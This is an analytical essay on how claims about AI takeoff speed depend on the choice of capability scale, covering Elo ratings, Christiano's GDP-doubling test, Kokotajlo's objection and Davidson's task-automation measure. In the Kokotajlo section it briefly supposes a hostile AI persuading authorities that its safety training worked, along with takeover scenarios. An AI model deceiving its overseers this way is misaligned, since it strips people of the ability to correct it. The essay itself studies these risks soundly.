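# Which Claims About AI Takeoff Speed Survive a Change of Capability Scale

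## What it means for a takeoff claim to survive a change of scale

AI takeoff is a possible period in which AI systems go from roughly human ability to far beyond it. The idea goes back to the British mathematician I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that a machine able to outdo people at every intellectual activity would also outdo them at designing machines. It could then build a better successor, which could do the same. Good called the outcome an "intelligence explosion", and later writers call the process recursive self-improvement. Its speed matters because, as the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, quick progress would leave safety research and society less time to respond, and would widen the gap between a leading AI system and a rival a few months behind.

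In discussions of takeoff, people say that AI progress is exponential, that it is accelerating, that it has hit a wall, or that some new model was a leap. All of these claims compare amounts of progress. "Progress accelerated this year", for example, means that this year's gain was bigger than last year's. A ranking of systems is not enough to support such a claim, because we can know that system C is better than B and B is better than A without knowing whether the step from A to B was larger than the step from B to C.

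Benchmarks, the standard sets of tasks on which developers score their models, rank them fairly well. But usually nobody knows whether ten points near the bottom of a benchmark represent as much ability as ten points near the top. Ord thinks that even researchers who agreed on how to rank every AI system would have no agreed way to assign numbers to them, and that far fewer people have noticed this problem than have noticed the old dispute over what intelligence is. Elija Perrier (2025) complains in *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* that AI evaluation rarely engages with measurement theory, which deals with such questions.

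A *capability scale* assigns numbers to AI systems so that the more capable system always gets the higher number. An *order-preserving rescaling* replaces every number on the scale with a strictly increasing function of it, which leaves the ranking unchanged. A claim *survives rescaling* if no order-preserving rescaling changes whether it is true. The ranking is itself an idealisation, since one system may be better than another at mathematics but worse at remembering, and somebody must decide how to weigh the two. If we accept a ranking, we can prove which claims about speed survive.

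### Order, intervals and ratios

The vocabulary comes from the psychologist S. S. Stevens, whose *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (1946) sorted scales by how their numbers can be changed without losing information. On an *ordinal* scale only the order matters, so any strictly increasing function can be applied to the numbers. The classic example is the hardness scale for minerals, and Stevens also listed scales of intelligence. On an *interval* scale equal differences represent equal amounts, so one can only multiply every number by a positive constant and add a constant. A *ratio* scale also has a true zero and allows only multiplication by a positive constant.

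Temperature shows how a claim can depend on the scale. Suppose three days have highs of 10, 20 and 30 degrees Celsius, which are 50, 68 and 86 in Fahrenheit. The claim that the temperature rose by equal steps holds on both scales, since each step is 10 degrees Celsius or 18 degrees Fahrenheit. The claim that the second day was twice as hot as the first holds only in Celsius, because 68 is 1.36 times 50. The ratio is physically meaningful on the Kelvin scale, which starts at absolute zero, and there it is 1.04. If someone had instead ranked the days by feel, the numbers 10, 20 and 30 would give only their order, as 1, 2 and 9 would, and would no longer support the claim of equal warming.

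Patrick Suppes (1959), in *Measurement, Empirical Meaningfulness, and Three-Valued Logic*, turned this into a test for single statements. A statement that uses numerical quantities is empirically meaningful only if its truth value stays the same under every transformation the scale permits. "The mass of the sun is greater than 10⁶" fails because its truth depends on an unstated unit. The claim that the sun has at least ten times the earth's mass passes because it is true in any unit.

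In another of Suppes's examples, one closer to AI, a psychologist has a test that only ranks people. A subject aged 7 scores 3 and a subject aged 12 scores 7. Dividing score by age gives 0.43 for the younger and 0.58 for the older, so the older one seems to be ahead. But the psychologist could just as well have used 6 instead of 3, since 6 is still less than 7, and then the younger subject would be ahead with 0.86. A speed of progress has the same problem because it is also a quotient, a difference in score divided by a length of time. Surviving rescaling means passing Suppes's test on an ordinal scale.

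### One chess program, three descriptions

Chess offers an example whose facts are undisputed. The difference D between two players' Elo ratings determines the stronger player's expected score, which is 1/(1 + 10^(−D/400)). A lead of 200 points gives about 0.76. A draw counts as half a win, so the expected score equals the probability of winning only if there are no draws. Top players draw often, and *Rating competitors in games with strength-dependent tie probabilities* (2025), a study of correspondence chess, found that the odds of a draw rise with the players' strength until draws are nearly inevitable. The example therefore assumes a version of chess without draws, in which a program starts with the same rating as a fixed opponent and gains 100 Elo points a year.

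| Year | Elo lead | Odds of winning | Probability of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 1 | 100 | 1.78 to 1 | 64% |
| 2 | 200 | 3.16 to 1 | 76% |
| 3 | 300 | 5.62 to 1 | 85% |
| 4 | 400 | 10 to 1 | 91% |

The program's progress is linear in Elo but exponential in its odds of winning, which grow 78% a year. Its probability of winning rises more slowly each year, by 14, 12, 9 and then 6 percentage points.

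Elo ratings are based on the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of contests that gives each player a positive number called a strength. The odds that one player beats another are the ratio of their strengths. *Tied Pools and Drawn Games* (2025) writes the Elo rating as a fixed offset plus 400 · log₁₀(strength), where the constants are conventional. Papers sometimes report that chess programs, unlike AI systems in other domains, have improved only linearly. Ord replies that the same progress could equally be reported as exponential improvement in the odds of beating a player of fixed strength.

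Asking which of the two scales has real units doesn't settle this, because both do. *Technology Shocks, Relative Performance Measures, and Outcomes* (2026), an economic study of chess, notes that differences in Elo rating carry meaning, while the origin and the unit are conventions, which makes Elo an interval scale. Bradley–Terry strengths form a ratio scale, where only the unit is a convention, and each scale can be converted to the other. Chess ratings are therefore much better defined than most AI benchmarks, but they still don't determine whether progress was linear or exponential. AI researchers rate their own systems in the same way. *ArtifactArena* (2026), which pits objects designed by AI models against each other, reports Bradley–Terry strengths on the Elo scale, so a 400-point lead there also means odds of 10 to 1.

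The slowdown in the probability of winning is even more fragile, because it depends on the choice of opponent. Against a player who was 400 points stronger than the program at the start, the program's chances over the same four years are 9, 15, 24, 36 and 50%, so its yearly gains grow instead of shrinking.

### The shape of a single curve never survives

The same reasoning applies beyond chess. Let c(t) be the capability of the best AI system at time t on some scale, and suppose that it rises continuously. Let d(t) be any other continuous rising curve over the same period. Then some order-preserving rescaling turns c into d.

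We can construct a change of scale g that turns c into d by matching the levels the two curves reach on the same date. Since c always rises, it reaches each of its levels x on exactly one date, c⁻¹(x). We define g(x) as the level of d on that date, so g(x) = d(c⁻¹(x)). A higher x corresponds to a later date, when d is also higher, so g preserves order. At every time t, g(c(t)) = d(c⁻¹(c(t))) = d(t), which completes the proof.

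The chess program has c(t) = 100t, so it reaches level x at date x/100. If d is the exponential d(t) = 10^(t/4), the recipe gives g(x) = d(x/100) = 10^(x/400), which is the formula for converting an Elo lead to odds.

"Linear", "exponential", "accelerating" and "slowing down" therefore never survive a change of scale when they describe a single curve. This is true even if we allow only *smooth* rescalings, meaning those with a continuous, positive slope everywhere. If c and d both have continuous, positive slopes, then so does g, so a smooth rescaling still turns one into the other. "Faster than exponential" does not survive either, although Ord shows that *singular growth*, in which a quantity exceeds every finite value before some finite date, carries over from a scale to its logarithm.

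Few claims about a single capability curve hold on every scale. A year without progress is flat on all of them. A jump from one level to a higher one, with nothing in between, remains a jump, though changing the scale can make it any size.

### Dates and matches always survive

A rescaling g is strictly increasing, so c(t) is at least L exactly when g(c(t)) is at least g(L). The date at which a system first reaches a level, called a *level crossing*, is therefore the same on every scale, provided one converts the level too. For example, a lead of 200 Elo points converts to odds of 3.16 to 1, and the program reaches it in year 2 on both scales. A *milestone* needs no conversion because it fixes the level by something observable, such as winning a match against the world champion.

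The time between two crossings also survives a change of scale. The program takes two years to go from even odds to 3.16 to 1, and two more to reach 10 to 1. To conclude from these durations that it improves at a constant speed, we must also assume that the two stretches cover equal amounts of chess ability, which is again a claim about intervals.

*Matching claims* state that one system equals another in capability. They survive because g sends equal numbers to equal numbers and unequal numbers to unequal ones, so two systems that match on one scale match on all of them. This lets us state lags without a unit of capability. For example, if a small model is as good as the best model of eighteen months ago, it is eighteen months behind. One can also state the distance as the extra computation an older training method would need to produce an equally good model.

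Matching claims can even support a strong conclusion about speed. Ord imagines that human researchers alone would have moved capability along a curve A(t), and that AI research assistance speeds this up to A(10t), which amounts to "a decade of human-only progress each year". If both curves are rescaled by any g, the assisted curve, g(A(10t)), is still the human-only curve, g(A(t)), at ten times the pace. The tenfold speed-up therefore holds on every scale, even though the shape of each curve depends on the scale. Once AI systems do much of the research, however, nobody can observe the human-only curve, so it has to be estimated.

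### Ratios of speed survive at a common level

A speed does not survive a change of scale, since even a change of unit alters it. By the chain rule, the speed on the new scale is g′(c(t)) · c′(t), the old speed times the slope of the rescaling at the system's current level. Suppose two systems pass through the same level L, perhaps years apart, with speeds u and v. On the new scale their speeds are g′(L) · u and g′(L) · v. The factor g′(L) cancels, so the ratio is still u/v. Such a *same-level comparison* survives every smooth rescaling whose slope at L is not zero. At a kink, g has two different slopes, so there is no single factor to cancel, and where the slope is zero, the ratio is undefined.

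If one chess program gains 100 Elo points a year and another gains 200, and each is measured when it is level with the fixed opponent, the second is twice as fast in Elo, in odds and in probability of winning. Their odds rise at rates of 0.58 and 1.15 a year, and their probabilities of winning rise at 14 and 29 percentage points a year. If the second program is instead measured when it leads the opponent by 400 points, it is still twice as fast in Elo, but it is twenty times as fast in odds and only two thirds as fast in probability of winning. So when programs are compared at different levels, the choice of scale can change which one is faster.

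The same cancellation applies to a sudden break in a trend, because a system's capability is practically the same just before the break and just after it. If the chess program gains 100 Elo points a year until the end of year 2 and 200 a year from then on, its speed doubles at that moment on every smooth scale. It goes from 1.8 to 3.6 a year in odds, and from 10.5 to 21 percentage points a year in probability of winning. The cancellation does not apply to a gradual speed-up, because capability rises between its beginning and its end.

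The calculus uses speeds at an instant, but real data only give average speeds over some period. If an analyst compares the program's average gain in the year before the break with its average gain in the year after, the second is 2 times the first in Elo, 4.9 times in odds and 1.2 times in probability of winning. With one month on either side, the ratio is between 1.9 and 2.2 on all three scales. An estimate of a break is therefore more trustworthy when there are more data close to it.

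The scale itself may also produce a bend in the graph. If a test's designers happened to include many problems just above a certain difficulty, scores would start to climb faster when models reached that level, whatever the models' real rate of improvement. Anyone who infers a break in AI progress from a bend in a graph is assuming that the scale didn't cause it.

### Vaintrob's division of benchmark uses

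In practice, much of this concerns how to use a plot of benchmark scores. In the forum post *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem*, Lizka Vaintrob (2026), who disclaims any real background in benchmarking, lists acceptable and unacceptable uses that agree closely with the proofs. The acceptable uses include ranking models roughly, tracking whether a model can do a particular thing yet, measuring the lag between different types of models, and measuring how quickly the cost of running them falls. These are rankings, level crossings and matching claims. Vaintrob adds that ratios can cancel out doubtful units, as happens in a same-level comparison.

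The forbidden claims include statements that progress is slowing down, that a new model was a major jump, or that AI is more than halfway to superhuman coding, as well as forecasts that extend a trendline. All of them depend on the spacing of the scores. Vaintrob argues that this spacing is meaningful only if scores are proportional to the thing one wants to measure, and that the usual "grab-bag" of tasks doesn't guarantee this, because the designers' choice of tasks stretches some regions of the scale and compresses others. The post compares this distortion to a warped projection, which is an order-preserving rescaling as long as the warping keeps the scores in the same order.

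Vaintrob's worked example is FrontierMath, a benchmark of difficult mathematics problems with 300 problems in its main part. A model that solves half of them is probably better at mathematics than one that solves a third. But suppose a new model solves 60 more than its predecessor, a jump of 20 percentage points. A new training method may really have sped up progress, or the 60 problems may all have required the same skill, which the new model had picked up. The score alone is not enough to tell which happened. Even the ranking of models was sometimes inconsistent. In December 2025, one Gemini 3 model solved more of the main problems than another (about 60% against 40%) but appeared to solve fewer on the hardest tier (about 5% against 20%).

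The ban on trendlines applies only to the method of drawing a straight line, which depends on the scale. A prediction such as "Models will reach 80% by the end of the year" survives any rescaling because it names a level and a date. Someone who saw only the chess program's first year, when its winning probability rose from 50% to 64%, and extended that line would predict 106% in year 4. The same method in Elo gives 91%, which is right, but only because the example stipulates steady progress in Elo. Forecasters can check afterward which scale gave straighter lines, and a good record is a reason to keep using that scale for forecasts.

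Vaintrob makes an exception for benchmarks with more natural units. Some directly estimate real-world quantities: the profits of AI agents, how much faster people work with AI help, or the *time horizon*, which is the length of task, in human working time, that an AI system completes with a stated probability. Others are "toy" metrics whose units belong to the activity itself, such as Elo. Vaintrob is warier of indices that merge many benchmarks into one number, partly because twenty benchmarks with the same trend may provide about three independent pieces of evidence.

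The exception holds for the quantity itself, but not for capability. Rescaling capability doesn't change whether an agent's profits doubled. Elo is also on the list of exceptions, yet the chess program's improvement can still be linear or exponential, depending on the scale. Inferring from doubled profits that capability doubled requires the further premise that capability is proportional to profit, and Vaintrob found such proportionality missing in ordinary benchmarks.

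### Failing the test does not make a claim false

In this literature, a statement is *meaningful* if changing the scale of measurement doesn't change whether it is true. *Ratios and Meaningfulness in Measurement* quotes the measurement theorist Roberts, who warned in 1985 that "Meaningfulness is not the same as truth". "I weigh more than the elephant in the zoo" is meaningful because it is false on every scale of weight. "This room is twice as warm as it is outside" is not meaningful, because whether it is true depends on the temperature scale.

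Naming the scale fixes the second sentence. "The program's odds of winning grew exponentially" is true, though people can still dispute whether odds are the right measure, and there may be good reasons either way. A bookmaker has reason to track the odds, while a professional whose income depends on the number of games won has reason to track the probability of winning, and will find that the last hundred Elo points added less to their income than the first hundred.

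Psychologists constantly average scores that are strictly only ordinal. Stevens thought banning this would probably serve no good purpose, since it often gives useful results, but he advised caution about the conclusions. Some statisticians would loosen the rules further. In *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, Velleman and Wilkinson object that people who apply the typology ignore decades of development in data analysis. Their objection is about which statistics are useful to compute, and it doesn't affect the proofs about rescaling.

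A remaining question is whether one scale could be the correct one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* describes how the same question arose for temperature. Different thermometer fluids expand at different rates, and the rates are not proportional to each other, so equal steps on one thermometer are unequal on another. The physicist Ernst Mach concluded in 1896 that there was no fact about which fluid expands evenly until people chose a standard. Realists about measurement answer that this view makes it hard to explain why newer instruments are more accurate than older ones, or why quite different procedures tend to agree. They have a strong case for temperature, because thermodynamics linked differences in temperature to differences in other physical quantities.

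AI capability has no comparable theory, and progress is linear on some measures and exponential on others. Ord leaves open whether there is a fact about which measure is more natural. So for now, anyone who says that AI progress is exponential needs to specify a scale and give a reason for choosing it. The easiest reason is that the scale uses units people cared about long before AI systems existed, and money is the obvious candidate.

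## GDP doubling times: Christiano's test for a slow takeoff

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, proposed the best-known definition of takeoff speed in terms of economic output. Christiano's 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds* predicts a slow takeoff, in which world output (global GDP, adjusted for inflation) doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Christiano also expects an eight-year doubling before a two-year one. Takeoff is fast if a one-year doubling arrives with no four-year doubling before it. *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff*, a survey of how people use the term, notes that output may also never double within a year, and calls this "no takeoff".

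Even a slow takeoff would be much faster than current growth. World output now grows by about 3% a year, which doubles it in 23 years, while doubling in four years would take growth of 19% a year. The four-year doubling also has to end before the one-year doubling begins. Otherwise every takeoff would count as slow, because any year in which a growing economy doubles lies within a four-year period in which it at least doubles.

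### What Christiano and Yudkowsky expect

Christiano argues that a somewhat worse version of a technology is usually easier to build and has almost as large an effect. So before anyone has AI that can double the economy in a year, companies should have AI that can raise annual growth to perhaps 50%, and they would have strong reason to sell it. He thinks this pattern has usually held in the past, with nuclear weapons as the biggest exception.

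The best-known opponent is Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone. Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) went through the essay passage by passage in a written exchange. Yudkowsky mainly expects the world economy to keep growing at around 5% a year until an AI kills everybody within seconds, with no period of extreme growth before then.

Yudkowsky argues that a precursor with 95% of the ideas often has far less than 10% of the impact. He could think of no company that had 95% of Jeff Bezos's ideas and now has a tenth of Amazon's market value. A tiny improvement can matter enormously, as in a nuclear chain reaction, which dies out when each neutron produces 0.999 new ones on average and grows explosively at 1.001. Yudkowsky also argues that law and bureaucracy limit how much AI can add to output. People can already design a vaccine in a day but need years to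 get permission to sell it, so AI that designs vaccines faster would add little.

The two also disagree about what to infer from chimpanzees, which have brains much like ours but almost no technology. Yudkowsky thinks this shows that a small change in design can produce a huge range of abilities at once. Christiano replies that evolution never selected chimpanzees for usefulness, whereas developers do select AI systems for it, so AI systems' usefulness should rise more steadily.

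Christiano thought it very likely that world output would grow by 10% in some year before any catastrophe. Yudkowsky found that hard to imagine, but agreed that if AI clearly caused such growth, it would look like the beginning of Christiano's scenario. Christiano has also put the probability of a fast takeoff, as defined above, at about 30%.

Christiano's test is hard to apply to Yudkowsky's scenario, because world output in the ordinary sense may never double in a year. Yudkowsky is willing to count an AI's consumption of the solar system as output, which makes the takeoff fast. Otherwise, GDP data up to the last day would look the same as in a world with no takeoff.

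### Growth paths that pass and fail

Suppose the annual growth rate doubles every year, from 3% to 6%, 12%, 24%, 48% and then 96%. Over the four years from 6% to 48%, output multiplies by 1.06 × 1.12 × 1.24 × 1.48 = 2.18. Output has doubled over four years before doubling in any single year, so this takeoff is slow. If the growth rate instead goes from 3% to 30% and then 300%, output quadruples in the last year. Over the four years before that, three at 3% and one at 30%, it rises by only 42%, so this takeoff is fast.

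Suppose instead that the growth rate rises by the same factor every year, that we count whole calendar years, and that growth in the first doubling year is exactly 100%. With a factor of 2.2, growth in the four years before it is 4.3, 9.4, 20.7 and 45.5%. Together those years multiply output by 2.00, so the takeoff is only just slow. With a factor of 2.3, it would be fast. But the result also depends on the initial growth rate. If growth starts at 3% and rises by a factor of 2.3 each year, it eventually goes from 84% to 193%. The four years before the 193% year multiply output by 3.1, so this takeoff is slow.

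Someone can consistently predict both a slow takeoff and growth that would make output infinite at a finite date. Let output be Y = K/(t* − t), where K is a constant and t* is the date at which the formula gives infinite output. Output doubles in four years, from K/8 eight years before t* to K/4 four years before. It later doubles in one year, from K/2 two years before t* to K one year before. The takeoff counts as slow because the four-year doubling ends two years before the one-year doubling begins, even though output becomes infinite a year after the one-year doubling ends.

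A comment on the forum post *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* assumes that AI can fully substitute for human workers, so total output is human output plus AI output. Suppose AI output triples every year. Total output first doubles within a year when AI output grows from matching human output to three times as much, which takes the total from two units to four. Four years before AI matched human output, it produced only 1/81 as much. Over those four years, the growth in AI output almost doubles total output, and ordinary growth in human output makes up the difference. Total output therefore doubles over four years before it first doubles within one, so the takeoff is slow by Christiano's test.

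This result depends heavily on AI output tripling every year. If AI output quadruples every year and human output grows by 3%, total output rises by only about 67% in the four years before its first one-year doubling. By Christiano's test, that is a fast takeoff, even though AI output grows at a constant rate throughout.

AI Impacts, a research group, has looked for historical cases in which output doubled without first doubling over a period four times as long, which would be precedents for a fast takeoff on a longer timescale. It placed them between 10,000 BC and 4,000 BC, around when farming spread. Figures for that period are weak evidence because they are mostly population estimates combined with an assumption about output per person.

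### Output replaces capability

Christiano's test survives every rescaling of capability because it never mentions capability, only GDP figures and the order in which they double.

Part of the GDP test's appeal in the exchange with Yudkowsky was that it doesn't require a scale of AI capability. When Christiano asked whether one could measure how fast AI researchers improve their systems, Yudkowsky said one obviously could not, and asked, "What would even be the Y-axis on that graph?" Christiano later said that the only general way to decide whether a development was a big deal had been whether it was worth a lot of money.

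The test does need a ratio scale of output, because doubling is a ratio, and squaring the output figures can change the result. In the path with growth of 3, 30 and 300%, output rises by 42% in the four years before the last one. Its square rises by a factor of 2.02 over those years, so squaring turns the fast takeoff into a slow one when doubling times are counted in whole years. Nobody has a reason to square GDP, but the choice of price index can also change the shape of the growth curve.

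Suppose an economy produces 100 translations and 100 haircuts, at a dollar each. Four years later, AI has cut the price of a translation to 5 cents and people buy 1,000 of them, while the price and number of haircuts are unchanged. At the old prices, output has risen from $200 to $1,100, a factor of 5.5. At the new prices, it has risen from $105 to $150, a factor of 1.43. Whether output has doubled in four years therefore depends on which prices are used to measure it.

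Both calculations are correct, and economists often compromise between them. The official US figures use the geometric mean of the two factors for each pair of neighbouring periods and multiply the results together. Applied to the example in one step, this method gives a factor of 2.8. It weights each good by its share of spending, so a good that becomes very cheap gradually loses influence on measured growth unless people buy enough to make up for the lower price. If translations lost their share of spending this way, haircuts would hold back measured growth however many translations AI produced.

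New goods are harder still, because a product that did not exist four years ago has no old price. Statisticians can estimate the price at which the first customer would have bought it, but the estimate depends on their model of demand. They must also decide how to value an AI service that companies give away. Yudkowsky raised a related problem about Codex, an early AI coding assistant from OpenAI. He argued that if several companies sell similar assistants, competition may keep the companies' earnings far below the value that programmers get from the assistants.

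The test is still useful, because two people can bet on it if they agree in advance on the price index and the rule for new goods. But their bet would be about growth as measured by that index, and a change in method could reverse the result without any change in AI.

### Kokotajlo's objection

Even perfect output figures would help us judge takeoff only if AI's other effects arrived together with growth. Christiano assumes something like this, and regards rapid growth as a good indicator of other transformative effects, including military ones. The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo disputes this in *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds* (2020).

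Kokotajlo argues that the important date for AI risk is the "point of no return", when people lose most of their ability to reduce that risk. Certain AI capabilities would cause it after some delay, and perhaps quite different capabilities would speed up the economy after some other delay. Anyone who expects the two events to coincide has to show that both the capabilities and the delays are similar.

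Kokotajlo gives several reasons why the point of no return could come first. To automate most jobs, AI has to be cheaper than human workers, whereas a single system that costs a million dollars a day might be enough to steer a political faction. Power can also change hands faster than companies can build factories and win markets. Hernán Cortés conquered Mexico in two years. An AI hostile to human interests might only have to persuade the authorities that its safety training had worked and that the remaining critics were paranoid. Rival superpowers might also keep their best AI secret, so it never reached the market.

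Two of Kokotajlo's scenarios show how the test can mislead. In one, companies take years to deploy new technology. By the time research suddenly speeds up, people have seen impressive AI products and small failures and are already alarmed. Growth then jumps from 3% to 300% with no period around 30%, so the takeoff counts as fast despite years of warning. In the other, a government takes over a country's large computing centres and builds a human-level AI that costs $10,000 per hour of thought. The AI soon outmanoeuvres its opponents but is too expensive to transform the economy quickly. Output doubles in four years before it doubles in one, so the takeoff counts as slow, although people had almost no time to react.

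Kokotajlo prefers to define a slow takeoff by conditions before the point of no return, such as whether there are warning shots, whether people are worried, and whether several projects share the lead. These conditions don't depend on a capability scale either, but Kokotajlo admits that they lack the precise criteria that make Christiano's definition easy to apply.

The historical evidence is mixed. Kokotajlo points out that by 1700 Europeans ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, long before world growth picked up around 1850. A commenter on the forum version of *Against GDP* replied that growth had already sped up by 1700. Britain's population, a rough stand-in for its output, grew by 0.14% a year from 1000 to 1500, by 0.39% from 1500 to 1700, and by 0.76% from 1700 to 1820. Even 0.14% was fast for the time, because 6,000 years at that rate would have produced roughly 4,000-fold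 growth, while standard estimates are around fiftyfold.

Kokotajlo conceded that the precedent was weaker than it had seemed and that the GDP of the most advanced countries is a better measure than world output. But he still held that by 1700, when an observer could first have noticed a new era of growth, the point of no return had already passed.

Christiano was not persuaded by the essay's main argument. According to Kokotajlo's later review of the essay, Christiano replied that companies will develop AI products much faster than earlier products, so they will have months or years to deploy them and accelerate the economy before much better versions exist. This dispute is about which of two events comes first, so changing the capability scale doesn't affect it either. The answer depends on how long deployment takes, and there is now some evidence about that from the US economy.

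### AI in the GDP figures of late 2026

*The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026), by the economist Jason Furman, uses the Federal Reserve's model of the economy to estimate how much the AI boom has raised US GDP. Data-centre investment has surged since mid-2024, and by the third quarter of 2026 it was 1.3% of GDP above its earlier trend. In the model, this raised GDP by only about 0.3%, mainly because roughly three quarters of the extra spending went on imports, which don't count towards US output. Adding the stock market boom, which encourages people to spend more, brings the effect to 0.6%. Furman cautions that this is just one model.

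Christiano's test uses world output, so it should count the imported chips, which are part of another country's GDP. But the estimate covers only demand from the boom and leaves out any gains in worker productivity from AI. Furman sees signs of such gains and calls them "debatable and not large".

Carollo, Crane and colleagues at the Federal Reserve reached a similar view in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (2026). They find that AI's effect on productivity growth appears small so far, and that the recent pickup in productivity probably has causes older than generative AI. They also find that people and firms are adopting AI rapidly, but that most firms use it little or not at all.

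In July 2026, Furman told the journalist Feng (2026), in *AI真的提高了生产力了吗* ("Has AI really raised productivity?"), that AI may have added about half a percentage point to US productivity in total since 2019. He said that perhaps a tenth of firms have become much more productive by using AI, while some others have become less productive because they hired people to experiment with it. Furman expects productivity growth to rise from 1.5% to about 2.5% a year, and rejects the 10% that some people in Silicon Valley hope for. Even 10% a year would raise output per hour by only 46% in four years, so GDP would not double in that time without a large increase in hours worked.

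The investment boom fits Christiano's picture better than Yudkowsky's. In 2021, Christiano expected trillions of dollars of investment, soaring valuations of AI companies and high prices for chipmaking inputs, probably along with trillions in revenue. Yudkowsky replied, "this all sure does sound 'pretty darn prohibited' on my model". By late 2026, spending on US data centres and their equipment had reached about $840 billion a year. Seven companies at the centre of the boom had more than tripled in value since the release of ChatGPT, and memory chips had become more expensive. The large gains in output that Christiano also expects have not yet appeared.

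That is compatible with both views. Slow deployment would explain it, and so would the legal barriers that Yudkowsky expects to keep AI out of much of the economy. The forum post *Extreme GDP growth is a bad operating definition of “slow takeoff”* warns that, with such barriers, the world could have very strong AI tools with no visible effect on GDP. Even a gradual takeoff would then fail Christiano's test.

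Each year of ordinary growth also makes it harder for a takeoff that starts soon to count as slow. If world output grows by 3% in both 2025 and 2026, and a one-year doubling begins in January 2029, output must grow by an average of 37% a year in 2027 and 2028 for the takeoff to be slow.

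## The time between milestones: from human level to superintelligence

One can also time a takeoff without looking at the economy, by measuring the time between two levels of AI ability. In the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom measured from when a system is roughly as intelligent as a human to when a system is vastly more intelligent than all of humanity combined. According to the survey *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff*, Bostrom's slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes, hours or days. Bostrom thought a slow takeoff would give governments time to react and let developers test each system before building a stronger one.

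The time from human level to superintelligence stays the same under any order-preserving change of capability scale, because each end is the moment when capability reaches a particular level. Elapsed time is measured on a ratio scale, so we can also say that one takeoff lasted twice as long as another.

How long takeoff lasts depends on which capability levels we choose as its start and end. If we know only how the levels rank, we can conclude only that raising the start or lowering the end cannot make takeoff longer. How much shorter it becomes depends on how AI actually develops. Two people who agree about every future AI system can still disagree about whether takeoff was fast if they choose different levels. The researcher Tobias Baumann objects to thresholds such as "human-level" because AI will probably pass people in some domains long before others, so there may be no single date on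 which it reaches human level. He would instead track how quickly autonomous AI systems' share of world economic activity rises.

### How long chess and Go programs took to pass people

The objection is much weaker within a single game, where we can look up the dates. In 1967, the MIT program Mac Hack became the first program to beat a person in a chess tournament. Deep Thought beat the grandmaster Bent Larsen in 1988, and Deep Blue won its match against Garry Kasparov in 1997. In Go, Albert Zobrist wrote a program around 1968 that could beat absolute beginners. AlphaGo beat the professional Fan Hui in October 2015 and the top-ranked player, Ke Jie, in May 2017.

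| Interval | Chess | Go |
|---|---|---|
| From the first wins against amateurs to beating the top-ranked player | 30 years | about 49 years |
| From the first win against a grandmaster (chess) or professional (Go) to beating the top-ranked player | 8½ years | 1½ years |

So Go took longer than chess when measured from amateur level, but much less time when measured from professional level. The choice of rating scale doesn't affect either result. But "amateur" covers a wide range. Mac Hack's opponent was a tournament player, while Zobrist's program could beat only novices, and Go programs didn't reach strong amateur level until around 2010. If we measure both games from strong amateur level, Go also took less time.

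These intervals show that "roughly human-level" covers a wide range of ability, since programs can take decades to cross the human range even in one game. They are poor evidence about how long a takeoff would last, because people did the research that improved these programs, while AI systems would do much of the research in a takeoff.

### Davidson's version: from 20% of tasks to all of them

In 2023 Tom Davidson, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, published a report that replaced "human-level" with a measure of how much human work AI could do. Davidson's takeoff starts when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, and ends when it could readily automate all of them. "Readily" means that organisations would profit from making the necessary changes and could make them within a year if they prioritised it. There must also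 be enough computing power for AI to replace everyone who does those tasks. The definition doesn't require actual deployment, so companies that are slow to adopt AI would delay GDP growth but not the milestones.

Takeoff as Davidson measures it ends at about the point where Bostrom starts measuring. Davidson defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can do all cognitive tasks as well as a professional, and he expected superintelligence less than a year after AGI. A three-year takeoff in Davidson's sense could therefore be followed by a takeoff of a few months in Bostrom's.

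To estimate the duration, Davidson asked how much more effective compute (training compute adjusted for better algorithms) AGI would need than the 20% system. The best guess was 10,000 times as much, or four factors of ten, but anything from one to eight factors of ten seemed plausible. The evidence was thin. Scott Alexander describes some of the considerations on the blog Astral Codex Ten. Perhaps a person of low ability can do 20% of jobs, and judging by brain size, the gap between that person and a very able one is less than a factor of ten. But the gap between GPT-3 and GPT-4, two OpenAI models about a factor of 100 apart, looked smaller than the gap AI still had to cross.

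Human investment alone would raise effective compute by about half an order of magnitude a year, so takeoff would take eight years. A fuller simulation, in which AI speeds up research and the economy as it improves, gave about five years with Davidson's best guesses. When Davidson ran it many times with different assumptions, the median was 2.9 years, and 80% of the results were between 0.8 and 12.5 years.

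Those figures are now dated, though the definition has held up better. Davidson's median date for AGI was 2043, and in early 2023 he thought AI could readily automate less than 1% of cognitive tasks.

### What the 20% mark contributes

Davidson calls the choice of 20% "fairly arbitrary". At 5%, a single success such as self-driving cars might be enough to mark the start of takeoff, and at 50%, AI might already have transformed the world. Davidson also estimates that automating a fifth of labour would be worth about $10 trillion a year, since world output was about $100 trillion and roughly half of it paid for labour.

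The eight-year calculation fixes the time from 20% to 100% but not when AI passes the percentages in between. To see how much depends on the mark, we can assume first that the share rises by the same number of percentage points each year, and then that it rises by the same factor.

| Start of takeoff | Years to 100%, if the share grows by equal amounts | Years to 100%, if it grows by equal factors |
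|---|---|---|
| 5% of tasks | 9.5 | 14.9 |
| 20% of tasks | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| 50% of tasks | 5.0 | 3.4 |

Moving the starting mark from 50% to 5% roughly doubles the length of takeoff in one case and more than quadruples it in the other. The time from 20% to 100% alone doesn't show which case applies. Reporting the dates when capability crosses several marks would help.

The length of takeoff also depends on how we weight the tasks. Suppose AI masters office work in year 0, programming in year 3 and everything else in year 6. If we weight tasks by economic value, and office work accounts for 15% and programming for 10%, AI passes the 20% mark in year 3 and takeoff lasts three years. If we weight them by hours worked instead, and office work accounts for 22%, AI passes the mark in year 0 and takeoff lasts six years. Takeoff ends in year 6 either way, because AI reaches 100% only when it has mastered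 every task.

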